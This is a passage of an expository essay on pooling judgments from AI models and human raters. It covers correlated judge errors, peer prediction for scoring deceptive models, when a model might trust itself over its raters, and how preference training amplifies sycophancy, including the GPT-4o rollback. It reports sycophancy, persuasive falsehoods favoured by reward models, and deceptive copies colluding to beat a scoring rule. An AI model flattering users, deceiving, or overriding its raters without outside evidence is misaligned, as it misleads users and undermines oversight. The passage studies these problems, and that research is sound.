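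The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent judges. On RewardBench, the majority scored 92.7% and the best single model 95.5%. Comparing the panel with the best single model is slightly unfair, because nobody could have known which model was best without an answer key. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced it, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

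Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They picture each vote as a hidden score that either passes a cut-off or doesn't, and estimate the correlation ρ between judges' hidden scores. For openly available models from different families it averaged about 0.6. If every judge is right with probability p, a majority of any size has a minimum error rate:

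error of an unlimited panel = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If each judge is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.59, the majority of an unlimited panel is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. Asking the same model several times is close to useless. The median correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers barely reduced the losses from mistakes.

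Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether a better way of counting votes would help. They collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models, for 125 votes a question, and tried five rules for choosing an answer: a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by the model's prediction of how popular its answer would be, and the "surprisingly popular" rule. They used four sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No rule consistently did better than taking a single answer.

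Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Every rule did about as well as chance on the questions about future events, but a vote can't help if each model is only guessing, even when the guesses are independent. The expert set had only 35 questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had kept questions that leading models failed. The models were right well under half the time on these, so a majority vote was bound to lower accuracy. On the factual questions, which are a fairer test, taking the majority of a model's own 25 answers raised accuracy from 74% to 80% for one model, from 75% to 77% for another, and not at all for the other three. With 100 questions, even the largest gain could be luck.

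Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each, with no right answer. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35 as measured by Cohen's kappa. This measure accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick B would not explain the agreement. The models seem to have reacted in similar ways to the same meaningless strings. Shared knowledge can't explain that, though choosing the same letter is very different from making the same mistake about medicine.

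Newer models have the same problem. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 15 models averaged about 0.75. Their majority vote didn't beat the best model, but it outscored 11 of the 15, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless conclude that majority voting does not help. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which they take to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

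Sometimes the mistake was in the test. One question that 14 of the 15 models got "wrong" had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Other questions relied on a document that the models had not received. When nearly every judge disagrees with an answer key, the key is worth checking as well as the judges.

### How often human raters are wrong together

Much less is known about human raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that their errors may be correlated because they share working conditions. Many work for a few large contractors, often in the same region, with the same schedules and software, and sometimes they read the same distressing material. Tired or upset raters might, for example, start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, and they would tend to do so at the same time.

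The paper illustrates the possible effect with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the same formula divides each group's votes by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters count as about 48. If the same raters worked in groups of 20, and different groups had nothing in common, they would count as about 345. Hiring from more contractors could therefore help more than hiring more people, if the contractors' working conditions differ.

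These numbers are assumptions. According to the September 2026 paper, nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate answers for preference training. Most of the evidence about strain comes from workers who screen harmful content, who may not be the same people as the raters.

The paper also distinguishes correlation from a shift in the average. Suppose 20% of ratings come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer. The overall preference for it rises by 3 points even if every rater's errors are independent. Adding raters would only measure the shifted preference more precisely. A high effective number of votes therefore doesn't show that raters are unbiased.

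Kohli comes closest to measuring this for human raters. On the three sets of sentence questions, the human labels gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models gave. But Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred for each question, without tracking who had given them. This method can detect questions that mislead many people, but not groups of raters who make the same mistakes because they shared training or working conditions. Also, the "correct" label was the majority answer of the same hundred people, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

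### Pooling votes when errors are dependent

Developers who know how their judges' errors are related can adjust for this when counting votes. Suppose models B and C are effectively copies that are right 70% of the time, and model A is right 80% of the time and independent of them. B and C accept a claim and A rejects it. If all three were independent, the claim would be 58% likely to be true. But B and C amount to one vote, and A is more reliable than either of them, so the claim is only 37% likely to be true.

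A minority can be more likely to be right than the majority even when all the judges are equally accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each right 70% of the time, on true claims and false ones alike, and A's errors are independent of the others'. B and C always make the same mistakes on false claims, so they both accept a false claim 30% of the time. They never both reject a true claim, so exactly one of them rejects it 60% of the time and both accept it the other 40%. Acceptance by both multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33, while A's rejection divides the odds by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. If the odds were even to begin with, a claim that B and C accept and A rejects is only 36% likely to be true.

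*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. An Ising model gives each judge a tendency to vote one way and each pair of judges a tendency to agree or disagree. These tendencies can depend on the true answer. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that won two votes to one had a 3.8% chance of being right, while a calculation that assumed the judges were independent put it at 96.8%. Two of the three judges in that example are usually wrong, so it isn't a case of a competent majority being overruled.

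They also prove that dependence can be informative in itself. In an extreme case, every judge accepts half of all true claims and half of all false ones, so a single vote doesn't help tell whether a claim is true. But on each true claim nearly all the judges vote the same way, whether to accept or reject, and on each false claim they split about evenly. With enough judges, one can tell true claims from false ones almost perfectly by how lopsided the vote is, regardless of which side wins. The votes of a panel with about 2.2 effective votes may therefore contain more information than two independent judges would provide, even if, as Kohli says, no weighting scheme could extract a third independent perspective from them.

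The method needs no answer key because it infers both the judges' tendencies and the likely answers from a large set of votes. With six models as judges, it was right about 90% of the time on whether a passage answered a question, compared with 80% for a simple majority. It scored 79% against 69% on whether a comment was toxic, and 68% against 60% on whether a summary was accurate. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare it with other ways of voting but not with the best single judge, which tends to beat panels of models. In a later version with ten judges, they again found gains of 6 to 10 percentage points over voting that assumes the judges are independent.

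Other results are less encouraging. Kohli's weights, designed to cancel out correlated errors, closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel and independent judges on RewardBench, but did worse than a plain majority on another dataset. Li and Hai reduced the penalty for a panel's mistakes from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale just by changing how many approvals an item needed, according to which kind of mistake carried the larger penalty. Allowing for dependence between judges as well reduced it only to 50.8.

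No method of this kind can detect a misconception that all the judges share if the votes look the same as they would if the judges were all correct. Developers who had only the votes of the nine raters in the misconception example would see many unanimous verdicts and might conclude that those questions were easy. They would need some questions with known answers to discover that about half of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. Even then, the pattern might not hold for a new subject.

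### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another way to find a correct minority. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people say yes, and expect 95% of others to agree with them. The 20% who say no know that most people will get it wrong, and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is

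0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92

so people expect 8% to say no. In fact 20% do, and the rule picks "no". It would work in the same way for the five Monty Hall raters if the one who answers "switch" knows how many people get the puzzle wrong, and the other four see nothing to disagree about.

In the original experiments with people, the rule made fewer mistakes than a majority vote. Prelec and colleagues also proved that it gives the right answer under certain conditions, including that people answer honestly, start from the same background assumptions, and make unbiased predictions about others.

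Those conditions matter because a mistaken minority may also know that it is unpopular. Suppose 80% of people correctly say that Harrisburg is the capital and expect 95% to agree, while 20% believe it is Philadelphia and realise that most people disagree. The numbers are the same as before with the answers reversed, so the rule would now pick Philadelphia. A conspiracy theorist who knows that few others accept the theory could benefit from the rule just as an expert could.

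Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the rule didn't work reliably for models. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. In an appendix, they write that the rule produced large gains on these questions, but this conflicts with their results for individual models, in which the rule was right only 8% to 29% of the time. On the other sets of questions, reversing the rule did no better than chance.

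The rule depends on a minority that knows the right answer and expects the majority to get it wrong. If models share their errors, there may be no such minority. The models were much better at predicting how other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using those predictions to find questions on which models are likely to make the same mistake. A system could then look up the answer, run a calculation or ask someone else.

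## When a model may trust itself more than its raters

According to the break-even calculation, a model that is right 95% of the time can keep its answer when three more raters disagree with it than agree, if each rater is right 70% of the time. The calculation assumes that the model's accuracy is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. The model's past disagreements with its raters are an obvious source for that estimate, though they may mislead.

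### Counting disagreements

Jonathan Vogel (2000) imagined a driver called Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge but has never checked it. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After enough readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has only compared it with itself. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen (2002) raised the same problem for colour vision. Someone who decides that a table is red because it looks red can't then use that judgement as evidence that his colour vision is reliable.

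Elga similarly argues that Ann can't learn she is better at sums than Ben just by comparing their answers. If a model counted each of 1,000 disagreements as its rater's mistake, it would violate the Independence principle and give itself a perfect record, and each rater could do the same.

Without some outside check, the number of disagreements doesn't even hint at who is better. Suppose a model is right on yes-or-no questions with probability p and a rater with probability q, and their errors are independent. They disagree with probability

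p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The rate at which a model and a rater disagree doesn't show which of them is more accurate. If one is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 34% of questions, whichever one is the model.

Adding a third judge can help show which judge is most accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time and two raters are each right 70% of the time, all independently, the model will agree with each rater on 66% of questions, but the raters will agree with each other on only 58%. An observer who assumed that all three were better than chance could infer that the model was the most accurate. But if the raters shared a misconception, they would agree with each other more often, and an observer using the same reasoning would overestimate their accuracy.

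### Evidence from outside the dispute

The most direct way to check whether a model is more reliable than its raters is to settle some of their past disagreements by a method that doesn't depend on either side's judgement, such as a measurement, a laboratory test or a later event. If the model was right in 15 of 20 settled disagreements, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, its chance of being right in the next one is (15 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 73%.

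Such a record can easily be misleading. Developers should pick the disagreements at random, because checking only those in which the model seemed most confident would overstate its accuracy on the rest. The questions should be of the same kind as the disputed one. Whoever settles them should not rely on the same model or a closely related one, which might repeat its mistakes.

A proof that anyone can check is useful even when the model has no track record. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents have solved several important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI released a formal proof of the Navier–Stokes result, and a computer can check every step. A sceptic can run the checker without trusting the model, but may still ask whether the formal statement matches the original question. For example, a flawless proof that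 the answer is 1/2 when the host opens doors at random would not apply to vos Savant's game.

Raters may also concede after seeing the model's argument. Their concession is stronger evidence that the model is right if they rarely concede to bad arguments. If they accept 80% of the model's sound corrections and 20% of its unsound ones, a concession multiplies the odds that the model is right by four. If they instead accept 60% of the unsound ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.33. Developers can estimate how often raters accept unsound corrections by showing them persuasive arguments for answers already known to be wrong.

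### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished research problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less without AI. They made the answers numerical so that they would be hard to guess. They then tested five AI agents on all 50 problems, once with web search and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both times, and the other three agents scored between 21 and 34.

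At first Astra seemed to have missed several more. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each case Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. The experts had no obvious reason to favour Astra, and they corrected their own calculations rather than simply accepting its answer. The record isn't perfectly independent, though, because some experts had used AI tools on their problems. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would also have counted as a success, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

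When an expert disagrees with Astra, the chance that Astra is right can be well below its 98% overall accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that "several" means five. With web search, Astra then disagreed with the experts' original answers on six problems and was right on five of them, or 83%. Without web search, it missed four problems. If it still got the same five right, it was right in five of nine disagreements, or 56%, although its overall accuracy was 92%.

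Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, but it solved both when it could search. A model that trusted its overall accuracy would have defended those rejections against experts who were right. The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that generates a given curve. Its solution involved some play on the wording, so that failure is weaker evidence about Astra's calculations.

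Astra's results are a good reason to recheck the expert's answer to a disputed calculation of this kind before marking Astra wrong. They are much weaker evidence about other kinds of judgement. The problems mostly required agents to adapt known techniques, and in the researchers' experience, agents are still poor at choosing which problems are interesting.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced the results of a study in *Science* that tested a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* began with a summary of two or three sentences. The physician or AI asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with access to the full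 case revealed only the findings they requested. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and accepted it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with this model on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and on 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists (Lapid, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026) and worked alone, so the study doesn't show how the system would compare with a team of specialists. The study also used simulated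 patients and didn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

Suppose MAI-DxO and one physician with references disagree about a difficult case. If their errors are independent, and they never make the same wrong diagnosis, the three possibilities have these probabilities before anyone compares the answers:

- only the system is right: 0.83 × 0.64 ≈ 0.53
- only the physician is right: 0.17 × 0.36 ≈ 0.06
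- both are wrong: 0.17 × 0.64 ≈ 0.11

When the system and the physician disagree, the system is right about 76% of the time, the physician about 9%, and neither about 16%. The system is therefore much more likely to be right, but it is still wrong in roughly a quarter of these disagreements. On the typical emergency cases, it would be right in 68% of disagreements.

A second physician can change which side is more likely to be right. Two independent physicians who are both wrong will seldom agree, because many wrong diagnoses are possible. Suppose two mistaken physicians agree 5% of the time. If both physicians give the same diagnosis and the system gives another, the physicians are right about 52% of the time and the system about 40%. But if a misleading clue makes mistaken physicians agree 30% of the time, the system is right in about 70% of such disagreements. Knowing that the system is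 83% accurate and each physician 36% accurate therefore isn't enough to decide whose diagnosis should prevail.

The system's own panel is one language model playing five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. This may help the system catch mistakes, but agreement among the five should not be counted as five independent votes.

### How often models guess

Without outside evidence, a model has to rely on its own sense of whether it knows the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It penalises models for guessing when they could have admitted that they didn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted not knowing.

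The rate can be high even for a leading model, and can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

These differences affect what an answer is worth. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of a set of questions. One guesses on 51% of the rest, so when it gives an answer, it is right with probability

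0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.51) ≈ 0.75

The other model guesses on 92% of the rest, and only 62% of its answers are right. Raters should take more notice when the first model contradicts them, even though both models know the same amount.

A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly everything, so a low rate is not a sign of knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest rate in one of its rankings, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A high rate doesn't show that a model would call its guesses certain, because the benchmark measures whether it answers, and a model may report low confidence when asked. Still, the results make a model's willingness to answer a poor reason to overrule anybody. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that weighting models' votes by their confidence did not consistently beat a single answer.

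### From an average to one answer

Even a model with an accurate overall score can be badly wrong about how likely it is to be right on a particular question. Disagreement tends to occur on questions that somebody is likely to be confused about. Suppose nine questions in ten are ordinary and the tenth is unusual, and a panel of raters gives a single yes-or-no verdict on each. Within each kind of question, the model's errors are independent of the panel's.

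| | Ordinary questions | Unusual questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| Panel is right | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |
| Model is right when they disagree | 84% | 26% | 58% |

The unusual questions are only a tenth of the total but account for almost half of the disagreements. If the model has only its average accuracy to go on, it should be 58% confident in a disputed answer, not 95%. If it can identify the question as unusual, it should defer.

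Better evidence would be a record of settled disagreements for each kind of question. The developers must be able to sort the questions without knowing who was right, such as by topic or by whether the model could look things up. Narrower categories make the record more relevant but leave fewer cases in it. For example, a model with 10,000 settled answers about medicine may have only three about the drug interaction in dispute.

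### Scoring answers without a trusted judge

For many questions no answer key exists, and the people who might write one know less than the model. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method called peer prediction to this situation. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant's score is

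log P(first answer, having read the second) − log P(first answer)

A participant scores well if its answer helps the expert predict the other participants' answers. The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes other people will make, whereas someone who gets it wrong can't predict a better answer than their own. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it never has to decide who is right.

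As an example with short answers, suppose everyone knows that 80% of people answer "1/2" to some version of the Monty Hall problem and 20% answer "switch". Those who answer "switch" expect 40% of others to agree, because their own success suggests that this version is fairly easy. The expert also knows these figures. If someone who believes "switch" answers honestly, her score against one other participant is log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.69 if he also answers "switch" and log(0.6/0.8) ≈ −0.29 if he doesn't, which gives her an expected score of about 0.10. If she pretends to believe "1/2", her expected score is about −0.08, so she does better by being honest.

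Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all participants and experts share the same background expectations, and everyone else is honest, nobody can gain on average by lying. If their expectations differ, the result still holds approximately for large groups drawn from the same population.

But a correct minority can still score worse than the majority on a particular question. If the other four participants all answer "1/2", the honest person above scores about −1.15 against them, while each of the four scores about −0.11. The scoring rule gives her a reason to report what she believes, but a developer can't use it to establish that she is right.

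In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The scoring used an expert with only 135 million parameters and no answer key. This second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In other tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

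The results for single answers are more modest. Qiu and colleagues ran an honest and a deceptive version of the same model on each question, and the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Using a larger expert could also worsen the results. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, scores correlated negatively with correctness (−0.16), whereas simply asking a model of that size to judge the answers gave a positive correlation (0.24).

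The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that participants in scientific subjects may have more similar background expectations. Popular misconceptions could be another reason for the poor result on general knowledge, since a familiar mistake is easy to predict.

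The proof doesn't cover collusion, because it assumes that only one participant considers lying. In a test with four copies of one model, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honesty still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The method also worked with participants from three different model families, so it doesn't just reward answers that sound alike.

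Shared errors are a problem even when every participant is honest. In the proof, an honest participant is one that reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. Four models that learned the same misconception from similar raters could all be honest, and each one's explanation would help the expert predict the other three models' answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. Developers could use the same set to check whether high scores go with correct answers in the subject under dispute, but only if the known answers came from somewhere other than the participants.

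## How training on rater preferences turns a shared error into a habit

A model can be more reliable than its raters and still learn to repeat their mistakes. Preference training makes the model more likely to give the answers raters prefer, even when it could have worked out the right answer itself. This is easiest to see when a user states a false belief and raters choose between an answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it.

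### When the fitted score follows the majority

With two answers, the fitted score ranks the majority's choice first, but with three or more it ranks answers by their average share of the votes, so the majority's favourite may not come first.

Suppose a user says that switching doors makes no difference, and five raters rank three replies. Reply A agrees with the user, reply B corrects the mistake clearly, and reply C corrects it clumsily. Three raters share the user's mistake and rank the replies A, B, C. The other two rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average share of the vote is 60%. Reply B gets two of the five votes against A and all five against C. Its average is 70%, so it receives the highest score.

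Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, treat this kind of result as a fault. They prove that it can't happen if exactly one rater judges each pair. Every share is then 0 or 1, so an answer's average depends only on how many pairs it wins, and an answer that beats all the others scores highest. However, each win then reflects only one rater's judgement. For pairs with several raters, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote before fitting, which also guarantees first place to an answer that beats all the others. That is a sensible aim on a question of taste, but in this example it would put the wrong answer first.

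The correct answer wins under standard fitting only because the developers also included reply C, which loses to it. If they had collected votes on just A and B, A would have won with 60%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ranking can depend on which alternatives the developers sample, even with unlimited votes. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of rater disagree about two answers, and raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two.

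The size of each win matters as well as the number of wins, because scores reflect the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another. Suppose 60% of raters prefer nine agreeing answers to a correction, but a tenth agreeing answer is so garbled that only 1% prefer it. The average log-odds in favour of agreeing are

0.9 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.36 − 0.46 ≈ −0.09

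The agreeing answers therefore score slightly lower on average than the correction, although raters prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that agreement can score lower on average even when raters prefer it in nearly every comparison, if it loses the few others by a wide margin.

### How optimisation enlarges a small majority

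Shapira and colleagues study one kind of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a false belief that the user states or implies. They assume unlimited comparisons and ideal optimisation, so training weights each answer by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of optimisation. The earlier Monty Hall calculation used the same weighting.

Let "agreement" be 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Training changes the model's rate of agreement by

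covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

with both taken over the untrained model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights, on average, than correcting ones. If p is the untrained model's rate of agreement, the change is also

p(1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / average weight

So the model comes to agree with the false belief more often exactly when the agreeing answers have the larger average weight.

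When optimisation is weak, an answer's weight is roughly 1 + β × score, so training makes the model more sycophantic if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between those averages equals the average log-odds by which raters prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones. Developers could therefore predict the direction of the change from the raters' votes.

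The prediction can fail when real votes don't fit the formula and raters are nearly evenly split. Shapira and colleagues calculate how far raters must lean one way to ensure that it holds. If the actual and fitted vote shares all lie between 10% and 90%, and differ by two percentage points on average, average log-odds above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22 are enough. A 60% majority has log-odds of 0.41, which is above this threshold.

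Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and the untrained model gives it 30% of the time. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and training multiplies them by (0.6/0.4)^β, where β is the strength of training. At β = 5 the multiplier is about 7.6, which raises the rate of agreement to 76%. At β = 10 the multiplier is about 58, which raises the rate to 96%.

| Raters who prefer agreement | Untrained model agrees | After strength 1 | After strength 5 | After strength 10 |
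|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 22% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

If raters vote independently and are each right 60% of the time, five more votes for an answer than against it also multiply its odds by 1.5⁵. Training at strength 5 therefore moves the model as far as those five extra votes should move a judge's credence. But developers choose the strength for its effect on the model as a whole, regardless of how many people voted on this question. If five such raters had split three to two, the net vote would be one, which would justify a rise from 30% to only 39%. If the raters all had the same misconception, their votes might not justify any rise.

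In the last row, the model is nearly certain of the truth before training. It agrees with the false belief only 7% of the time at strength 5, but 37% of the time at strength 10, so knowing the answer slows the change without preventing it. In the first row, where 60% of raters prefer the correction, the same training almost eliminates the mistake.

Strong optimisation also makes the best answers of each kind matter more than the average ones. In the example with the garbled answer, the average score predicts that agreement will fall, which is correct only up to an optimisation strength of about 0.1. Beyond that, training suppresses the garbled answer and promotes the other nine. By strength 5, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time agrees 75% of the time, almost as often as it would without the garbled answer.

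Training can also make a model agree less often if raters score a few corrections very highly. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, training at strength 1 raises the rate to 37%, but training at strength 2 lowers it to 13%. Developers can therefore make a model more truthful by finding corrections that raters like very much, even if raters dislike most corrections.

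### Whether reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favour a false belief. They used questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model with "Are you sure?", and for each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

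They also tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. If a model agreed 30% of the time and the reward model scored every agreeing answer above every correction, the selected answer would agree 94% of the time with N = 8, because it would be a correction only if all eight answers were corrections. In the experiment, raising N made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after preference training than before it.

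These results support the account of optimisation better than they support the account of where the bias comes from. The same reward model measured the bias and selected the winning answers, so the selection test mainly shows that a bias measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It doesn't show that raters' votes caused the bias. The instructions used to produce the two kinds of answer may also have changed their tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging style.

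### What raters reward

Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was an early attempt to trace sycophancy to raters. The researchers found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices.

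Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Even a preference this small could have a large effect under strong optimisation, as the 55% row of the table suggests.

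Sharma and colleagues also showed people pairs of replies to 266 misconceptions. One reply explained the mistake, and the other was a persuasive defence of it that a reward model had chosen from 4,096 attempts. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

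More recent work at Meta suggests that raters' preference for agreement is modest and often justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to rate how much each reply in three preference datasets endorsed what the user had said. The "gap" is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

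| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, which were common, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figures are close to the 60% in the worked example, but they include many cases in which the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Still, a reward model trained mostly on conversations in which the user is right could learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

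That kind of generalisation turns a mistake into a habit. A rater may favour a reply that agrees with the user because the rater shares the user's belief, or because agreeing seems kinder. In the second case, the votes can teach a reward model to favour agreement both with a user who says the chance is 1/2 and with another who says it is 2/3. As Shapira and colleagues point out, including both sides of a dispute in the training data doesn't remove this bias, because it is towards whatever the user believes.

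### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 1 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the correction still scores 0.2 higher overall, and training at strength 10 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to about 5%. If their weight is 0.6, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and the same training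 raises the rate to 54%.

Before the launch, OpenAI's test results looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call". None of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The users' approval was good evidence of what they liked in the short term, but much weaker evidence that the model's advice was sound.

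The company changed several things at once and didn't publish separate results for each, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment. It said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### How much of the habit comes earlier

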